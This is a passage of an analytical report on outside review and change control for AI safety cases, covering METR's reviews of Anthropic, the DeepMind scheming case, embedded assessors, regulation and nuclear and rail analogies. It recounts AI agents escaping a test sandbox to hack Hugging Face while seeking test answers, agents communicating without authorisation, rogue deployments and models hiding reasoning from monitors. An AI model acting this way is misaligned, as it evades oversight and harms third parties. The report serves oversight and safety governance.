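The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well and can get involved early, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. The House Transportation Committee's investigation of the 737 MAX cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of these employees perceived potential undue pressure. A 2020 law forbids manufacturers to interfere with these employees and gives the FAA a say in choosing them.

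The FAA keeps the final decision on whether to certify a new aircraft type, and it can ground aircraft already in service, as it did with the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. Before the crashes, its power to refuse was of little use, because its staff didn't fully understand MCAS and so had no reason to refuse. In AI, by contrast, outside reviewers have begun to learn a great deal about what happens inside the companies but have no power to refuse anything.

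### Six outsiders review DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an argument that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. It rests on two claims. The first is that a misaligned model could cause such harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances. The second, based on tests of both abilities, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

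*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped develop. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

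The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that they didn't all settle on the same few. They then drew up their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm and compared it with DeepMind's argument.

The reviewers found problems with the top claim before they reached any evidence. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether the "AI model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant one research group or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The case also didn't justify how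 long it would remain valid. This matters because the case said the model lacked situational awareness, an ability the developer was working to improve since it makes a model more useful.

The reviewers next looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be stealthier than nearly all of them to cause it. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either incident. Only the CrowdStrike outage was severe by the reviewers'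 definition, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen.

The reviewers weighed the test results as Assurance 2.0 recommends, but graded them in words instead of numbers because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. The results gave *moderate* support to the claim that the model did badly at the kinds of task DeepMind had designed, but only *weak* support to the claim the safety case needed, that the model lacks these abilities in real deployment. The two reviewers who did this work found the exercise valuable but its output not directly useful, and recommend it to others only if time permits.

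They also wrote three counter-cases, each arguing that part of DeepMind's case could not justify deployment:

- *The evaluations.* DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best. The situational-awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. Tests of behaviour on particular tasks also can't show by themselves that a dangerous ability is absent.
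- *Human oversight.* The case compared the model to an employee, but didn't specify what oversight it would be under. AI systems work faster than people, can all fail in the same way, and may produce more than anyone can read. Reviewers get tired, trust machines too much and work under time pressure.
- *Evidence about the product alone.* The case rested on tests of the model, with nothing about how the company had built it or would manage it. Aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and medicine don't accept product tests alone.

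The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although it may have been a research exercise. That standard is harsh for a research paper but useful to anyone thinking of relying on the argument. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and making its structure unusually explicit, and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Which findings carry over to control

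DeepMind argued that its model was unable to cause severe harm, so some of the criticism doesn't apply to a control-based safety case. A developer that assumes its agent will attack doesn't have to decide how much stealth or situational awareness severe harm requires. The doubt about whether the model was trying its best still applies, but in a control-based case it concerns the red team's attacks.

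The counter-case about human oversight applies more strongly to a control-based argument, because oversight is much of the evidence there and was only a background condition in DeepMind's argument. The counter-case about product evidence also applies, because Goals 11 and 12 in the GSN outline depend on what staff do after the test.

The scope of "internal deployment" also becomes more important. Control measures that are adequate for agents preparing training data in one research group may be useless for agents that can release software to a billion phones. The CrowdStrike outage shows how much harm one accepted change to widely used software can do.

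### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much more contact with the developer. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, it saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained other non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low, but thought Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning was imprecise. The claim might not hold for simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about being tested, so the model could in theory have done a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models.

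METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February report on Claude Opus 4.6, and a second version of the review covers Anthropic's revision of 3 March. METR mainly disagreed with the report about how much the alignment assessment could detect. The model might have recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so it could have missed more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

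Someone deciding whether internal use should begin can't rely on that last reason. For a model such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release, it may never become available.

The October 2026 review was smaller, and Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the review under a heading that says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

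In November, METR reviewed another part of the August report, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. This time Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

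| Review | What METR saw | Redaction and veto | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts and further non-public evidence | METR found the redactions in Anthropic's public report justified on balance | Sabotage risk is low |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | METR described the redactions in Anthropic's public report | Risk is very low but not negligible |
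| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review, and did neither | Risk is low, with doubts about the method |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR could say so | Risk was low, but an early warning threshold may have been crossed |

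METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time but found several of the arguments for it weak. The rating may well have been right despite those weaknesses. But a rail assessor who found the same weaknesses could send the safety case back and withhold a favourable report until the supplier had fixed it. METR could recommend more work, but the models stayed in use in the meantime. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR and a developer disagree about the rating itself.

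The November work also shows that a reviewer with deep access may rely on evidence that readers can't see. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But other experts can't check how METR interpreted the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

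### Four companies and a silent exit

The reviews of Anthropic's reports start from Anthropic's own argument, but METR built its own for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally.

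METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed against the safeguards). A control-based safety case is an argument about opportunity. METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to start one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

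This weakens any argument from control alone at that time. If small rogue deployments were plausible, then the safeguards didn't reliably prevent them, and the reassurance came from what the agents could not yet do.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. A month later, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the older terms, which required OpenAI's communications and legal team to review and approve the text (METR, 2026).

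Even the Frontier Risk Report was not designed to hold companies robustly to account, as METR acknowledges. Any participant could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore know which four companies finished, but can't tell whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its private report. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

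METR needs good relations with the companies to be invited back, and it says this affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to encourage comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. Boeing's delegated reviewers also faced pressure, in their case from their employer. Few assessors in any industry are as open about such pressure as METR, but readers still can't tell what the pressure changed in METR's work.

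### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators much deeper access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

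Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that bank regulators place inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors, and their regulator can order the bank to change what it is doing.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, all AI research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

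Apollo Research has the assignment closest to a safety case. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control measures, or those of their successors. The team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence on the third claim would be a valuable addition to a control-based safety case because it would come from real work rather than a staged attack.

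METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and may set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

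Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment. Its staff will see a few models, many transcripts from training and testing, and safety case documentation. OpenAI must approve each team member, decides on any request for further access and may ask for redactions, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

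The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this assessment about the models that get the least outside review. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring disagreements to it. The committee is therefore the nearest equivalent to the recipient of an assessor's report on a nuclear site. It can halt the release of a model under terms that Delaware's attorney general set in 2025, but internal use normally begins before release.

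OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with staff help assessors find their blind spots. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something.

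OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is fair for a first attempt, but the missing conversations make control measures harder to judge, because assessors are much more likely to learn from an on-call reviewer than from a monitoring dashboard that people have stopped reading certain alerts.

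### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 deals with internal use directly. A large developer must publish a framework that covers the risk of a model getting round oversight and explains how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to use a model extensively in-house. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and reports critical safety incidents. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. If a developer breaks the law or fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

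The European Union's AI Act is less clear. Its duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market. A non-binding recital says these duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue either way about an agent that writes the code for a commercial product. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks companies to assess risk throughout a model's life, and in many cases to use independent evaluators, but its main deadlines come before a model goes on the market.

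OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Safety cases document their assumptions in a similar way. Outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate", so a decision can go ahead without them.

Anthropic also has a framework for legal compliance. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

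Neither law requires anyone outside the company to approve an internal deployment. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict a model on the market or withdraw it, but this power does little about a model that was never placed on the market. California's attorney general can act only after a violation, and fully following a weak framework is not a violation. A court might order a company to stop in an emergency, but it would first have to learn of the emergency. In ordinary circumstances, only the developer's own staff and board members can refuse to let an AI agent start work inside the company.

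### Independence, access and speed

Developers have good reasons for not publishing everything. Anthropic says some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Details of the control measures must also stay secret from the agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. Computer security researchers commonly allow similar time for fixes.

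These reasons for limiting what assessors publish are much weaker as reasons for limiting what they see, and they don't justify letting the company choose the assessors, approve their staff or decide when they leave. ONR's inspectors work with information that would be dangerous if it leaked, and they don't need the operator's permission to ask for it. The public can't check most of what the inspectors see either, so it has to rely on their judgement. It has more reason to trust that judgement because the operator can't remove them.

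Finding reviewers with enough expertise is a harder problem. Few people outside the companies can judge whether a red team found the strongest attack an agent could make, and many of those who can have worked at an AI company or hope to. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which would remove the most direct financial conflict. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group. Until it did, it might be like the FAA with MCAS, which had full power to refuse approval but didn't understand the system well enough to know when it should.

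Developers' most practical objection to independent review is that it is slow. The review of DeepMind's case took three months and covered one round of comments. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its evaluation in September 2026. It also had benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee, and Anthropic could edit the text. METR calls the result a preliminary assessment. A company that releases models every few months won't wait three months for each review, and ten business days are not enough to examine a whole safety case.

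Some of the delay comes from the reviewers' lack of power. The DeepMind reviewers spent part of their three months reconstructing a system description and hazard analysis that the developer hadn't supplied. They wrote that closer contact with the developer could have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information first. A railway assessor can reject an incomplete case and request what is missing by letter.

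Assessors who stay at a company could also save time by reviewing the control measures before each new model arrives. Most of the monitors, permissions and on-call arrangements will carry over, so the assessors could then concentrate on whether the new agent is better at defeating them. They would have to do this before internal use begins. METR's October review of the misalignment section came out more than three months after 15 July, the last date the section covered, and staff had been using the models throughout.

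A developer could adopt the weaker of the nuclear industry's rules without waiting for a law. It would show its safety case to an outside assessor before each major internal deployment, and if it decided to go ahead against the assessor's advice, it would have to tell a named public authority why. The assessor could not stop the deployment, but the developer would have to defend its decision to someone it had not chosen, before the decision was final.

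## When a change makes the safety case invalid

An assessor can only judge the system that exists at the time of the review. If the company later switches to a new model or takes two reviewers off the night shift, its agents run under arrangements that nobody has assessed, even though the safety case looks the same.

Railways, nuclear operators and air traffic services deal with this through *change control*, a procedure for working out what a change does to the safety case before they make it. Suppose the railway in the level-crossing example wants to raise its speed limit from 100 to 120 km/h. It would go through five steps:

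1. Screen the change. Could it affect anything the safety case relies on? Fresh paint on the barriers couldn't, but a higher speed limit breaks a stated assumption.
2. Trace which claims it touches. At 120 km/h a train covers the 1,000 metres from the detector in 30 seconds. The barriers are down within 25, so they still beat the train, though the margin falls from 11 seconds to 5. It would be easy to stop there. But Goal 5 was that a signal stops the train short of the road if something fails, and braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the train now needs about 44% more track to stop.
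3. Reassess those claims. Engineers recalculate the braking distance and may find that the signal has to move. They don't have to repeat the timing tests, because a faster train doesn't change how quickly a barrier falls.
4. Approve or refuse the change. Someone other than the person who wants faster trains decides, and may attach conditions, such as moving the signal first.
5. Update the case. The railway replaces the old assumption, adds the new calculations and tells everyone who relied on the old limit.

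If the safety case had never mentioned braking, an engineer who followed these steps faithfully could still have missed the problem.

### Who decides that a change matters

No organisation can give every change a full review, so most of the rules concern which changes need one. Condition 22 of a British nuclear site licence requires the operator to classify modifications by their safety significance. Operators design their own categories, usually three or four, and commonly base them on how bad the result could be if the modification were badly conceived or carried out. If it could cause a serious release of radioactivity beyond the site, the proposal goes to the nuclear safety committee and normally to ONR as well. The operator's own engineers can approve modifications in the lowest category. A team can't get a lighter review by being confident in its design, because the category depends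 on what would happen if the team were wrong.

Condition 36 extends the same control to changes in the organisation. An operator that wants to cut its maintenance staff has to classify and justify the cut, much as it would a new pump. Under Condition 15 the operator must also review its safety cases periodically, usually with a major review every ten years. The major reviews cover things that nobody proposed as a change, such as ageing metal, better knowledge of earthquakes, and the combined effect of a decade of small modifications.

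In European rail, the company proposing a change decides whether it is significant. The law gives it six things to consider: how bad a credible worst case would be, how novel the change is, how complex it is, whether the company could monitor the change in use and step in, whether it could go back to the old system, and how the change adds to other recent ones that the company judged insignificant. A significant change needs a full risk assessment and a report from an independent assessment body. If the company judges a safety-related change insignificant, it has to write down why.

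The last of the six matters a great deal for AI companies, where staff may grant an agent one extra permission at a time. Each permission may be trivial on its own, but under the rail rule the company would have to assess the fifth together with the previous four.

In air traffic management, the provider makes only part of this decision. Under European rules, a provider notifies its authority of a planned change to its equipment, procedures or staffing arrangements. The authority then decides whether to review the safety argument, based on how severe the consequences could be and how complex or unfamiliar the argument is likely to be for that provider. If it decides to do so, the provider can't put the change into service until the authority has approved it.

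The United States has a more detailed test for its reactors in the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59. The operator may change a plant without prior approval if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in its licence and the answers to eight questions are all no. Four concern whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of accidents and equipment malfunctions already covered in the safety analysis report. Two concern whether it could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two concern whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release, and whether it departs from the report's calculation methods. If any answer is yes, the operator must ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence amendment.

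### San Onofre's new steam generators

Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the four steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them, so the tube walls are one of the barriers that keep radioactivity inside the plant.

The new generators, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had to fit the same space and do the same job, but their design was different. Each had 9,727 tubes where the old ones had 9,350, and the tubes were made of a different alloy. The internal structure and the supports that stopped the tubes vibrating were also different. Edison went through the 50.59 process and concluded that the new design did not itself need prior approval, though it did apply for amendments to some related technical specifications.

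On 31 January 2012, less than a year after Unit 3's new generators entered service, a tube in one of them leaked and operators shut the reactor down. Very little radioactivity escaped. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow through part of the generator. The faster flow made tubes vibrate in a direction that the supports did not adequately restrain. Edison never restarted either reactor and announced in June 2013 that both would close permanently.

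The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the agency had missed an opportunity in a 2009 inspection to find weaknesses in how Edison had screened the change. Critics argued that Edison should have sought an amendment for the whole replacement. An amendment would have involved more people in the review, but it might not have saved the plant. Under 50.59, engineers judge whether a change makes an accident more likely, and an engineer who trusts a faulty vibration analysis will answer no in good faith. NRC reviewers who started from the same analysis could have given the same answer.

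San Onofre's screening failure came from treating a new design as close enough to the old one. AI companies have even more reason to worry about this mistake, because a new model often fits into the same software as its predecessor, and an engineer can swap one for the other by editing a line of configuration.

### Changes that can undo a control-based case

The table lists six changes and the parts of the GSN outline for the training-data agent that each would reach first.

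| Change | What it reaches first | How the case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Goals 5 and 7 (the red team is good enough, and the agent's ability stays about the same) | The agent knows attacks that the red team could not devise |
| New tools or access | The assumption that the list of ways to cause harm is complete | An agent that could only edit datasets can now release software |
| More agents | Goal 11 (monitoring and review work as well as in the test) | Alerts arrive faster than reviewers can read them |
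| Longer tasks | Goals 6 and 8 (no much better attack exists, and monitors work on real attacks) | A plan spread over a week looks harmless in every hour that a monitor reads |
| Altered training | Goals 8 and 9 (monitors work on real attacks, and don't collude) | The model stops writing down what the monitor looks for |
| Fewer reviewers | Goals 11 and 12 (review works, and staff stop the agent at once) | A serious alert waits until morning |

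Suppose the company replaces the model behind its training-data agent with a successor but keeps the same tools, permissions, monitors and staff. Goal 4, that attacks succeeded at most 0.75% of the time in the control evaluation, is still true, but only of the old agent. Goal 7, that the agent wouldn't become much more capable during the year, may now be false. If the red team used the old model to help devise its attacks, Goal 5 is in doubt, and so is Goal 6, because the new agent may be capable of a better attack that the old one couldn't carry out. The monitors were trained to read the old model's written reasoning, so Goal 8 needs new evidence. Goal 9 does too if the company also rebuilds its monitors on the new model.

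The successor could affect goals 10 to 12 even though nobody changed the monitoring or the rota. It may run on different servers, which the monitoring has to reach, and if it works twice as fast, the reviewers could get twice as many alerts. An engineer who screened the change by asking whether the control measures had been altered would have answered no and missed these effects.

The company can do the quick reassessments first. Comparing the session records with the monitoring records takes an hour or so, and if the result is weak, the other reassessments are pointless until someone fixes the problem. Repeating the control evaluation, with the new model now helping the red team, might take weeks. Suppose the red team succeeds in 3% of its attacks, and the company had earlier decided to accept up to 5%. The case still holds, but the real agent would now exceed the limit if it succeeded more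 than about 1.7 times as often as the red team. Previously, it would have had to succeed more than six times as often. Whoever approves the change might reasonably allow fewer agents, or approve it for three months instead of a year.

### A training penalty that nobody meant to apply

Change control reviews proposed changes, but some of the changes that matter most to an AI safety case are accidents that nobody proposed. Anthropic, for example, learned only after METR asked that training might have put real pressure on a model's written reasoning. Suppose that a developer means to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but by mistake the penalty also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Suppose also that on a set of test tasks, the model takes 100 shortcuts before the training run and openly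 mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. After the run, it takes 60 and mentions 30.

A monitor that recognises a shortcut only when the model writes about it could catch at most 90% of the shortcuts before the run and at most half afterwards, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Hidden shortcuts have tripled, from 10 to 30. A team that tracked only the openly discussed ones would see a two-thirds drop and could easily think the model's behaviour had greatly improved.

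Nobody would send this change for screening, because nobody knows about it. A company can guard against such accidents by treating every training run as a change, whatever its staff think they altered. It could give the model the same set of planted opportunities to cheat before and after each run, and compare how many shortcuts the monitor catches with how many the model took. The company needs a way to tell whether the model took a shortcut without relying on the model's reasoning, which is easy for planted shortcuts and much harder for ones the model invents.

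### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

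OpenAI has not published a safety case for these tests, so its assumptions have to be inferred from its later accounts. It assumed that the isolated environment, which it had tested and validated, would contain the models, but they found weaknesses in it that nobody knew about. It also assumed that the greatest risks lay in internal deployment and its largest training runs, where it had concentrated its monitoring before the incident. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, later said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

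OpenAI had also left off the safeguards that its customers' agents run under. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI had a decent reason for leaving some safeguards off, because a test can't measure a model's maximum ability if a filter blocks the model from trying. But a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person needn't lower the agent's score. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If anything, removing the other safeguards was a reason to monitor these tests more closely than ordinary use.

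OpenAI's technical report describes the tests as routine, and for earlier models they presumably were. The change was putting a new, more capable model into an existing test environment. Under the rail criteria, this would have been hard to call insignificant, because the worst case was serious, the model was new, nobody was monitoring it in use, and an attack on another company can't be reversed. That is easier to see in hindsight. A screener who shared the company's low estimate of the model would have marked the worst case as mild, just as Edison's engineers trusted the vibration analysis.

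OpenAI also found later that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Agents that worked for longer, with larger reasoning budgets, were more likely to take part in the activity that led to the breach, and OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers can use. So at least three rows of the table applied together: a new model, altered training and longer tasks.

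### Warnings that did not reopen the argument

OpenAI had evidence against its assumption of isolation well before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the test, and the on-call staff who investigated advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts that alert among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. On 5 July, responders found that agents had seriously compromised an internal service. They took the service offline and closed the weakness they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following day agents were on the internet again.

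Each of these events was a rebutting defeater, direct evidence that the claim of isolation was false. OpenAI's security staff treated the July event as a fault to repair, and according to the published account they repaired it quickly. But the models had shown that they could find a weakness, and repairing it was little evidence that they couldn't find another. The leaders who handled the response didn't know about the earlier observations of agents communicating, or didn't realise how much they mattered. If one person had been responsible for a written claim such as "agents in this environment cannot reach the internet", the May team would have had someone to report its observations to.

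METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis in August, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the decisions in May and June that allowed the tests to continue. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

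Critics had already disputed OpenAI's screening in February. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for protection against misalignment when staff use certain models heavily. The critics said that GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered this requirement by reaching the "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. In July the models reportedly worked independently for days, and a critic asked where the safeguards were, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026).

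That criticism isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI was monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents by then. But if a safeguard is unnecessary only because a model lacks some ability, the company has to keep checking for that ability. OpenAI's condition for needing the safeguard went from false to apparently true in about five months.

### OpenAI's pauses and new requirements

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, while the company held back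 some larger training runs for longer.

OpenAI restarted smaller work first and used it to test the new safeguards. This was much closer to how a nuclear operator returns a plant to service than the two-day repair in early July had been.

The new monitoring requirements depend on a model's capability, so they apply automatically to a new model once OpenAI has judged how capable it is. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then its next major model, had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. It tightened the controls without waiting for a firm answer. Acting on a possibility that can't be ruled out is a good rule for screening, because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the company that wants to go ahead. That burden is considerable, since OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

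OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It will now test the alignment of models that only its own staff use. But Anthropic, its largest rival, said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted.

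On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time there was a safety case. By OpenAI's account, which IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the case took for granted that the model had no way to reach the internet, and that monitors would notice if it ever did. Monitoring did detect the access, but the assumption about the internet failed.

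Other training runs relied on the same restrictions, so fixing one run would not have been enough. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool-enabled use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and red-teamed the system again. It also decided not to resume training the model from the affected run, although the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. The pause ended on 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted it as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

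The contrast with early July is the best evidence so far that a written safety case changes what an AI company does. It is only one example, and much else had changed by September. OpenAI had been through a public disaster, and newspapers and legislators were watching it. Still, the company could identify the failed assumption and stop everything that depended on it, which is the purpose of tracing a change.

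Afterwards, OpenAI also changed the design by taking frontier training and evaluation offline. An offline environment requires fewer assumptions than one that has to filter a connection correctly every time. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that red-teaming the new environments exposed further weaknesses in their isolation.

OpenAI's technical report warns that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several apparently unrelated changes can combine into a gap over days or weeks. A railway engineer would be familiar with this problem. The report recommends that AI agents continually try to break the guarantees. This catches combinations of changes that nobody screened, but only when they break a guarantee that someone has written down.

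### Safety cases that update themselves

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes connecting the safety case to data from the system in operation. Engineers would identify where the argument is most uncertain, monitor data relevant to those points, analyse how the data affect their confidence, and change the system or the argument in response. They could write rules for some of this in advance. For example, if a measurement contradicts an assumption, a rule could mark every claim that depends on that assumption, or send an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence.

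Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They combine safety performance indicators, which makers of driverless vehicles already use, with arguments that software can check against the current state of the system. When an argument no longer matches the system, the software flags the claims that people have to review. The researchers demonstrate the method on a template for a safety case about offensive cyber abilities. The revision is only partly automatic, and they stress that getting the original argument right matters most.

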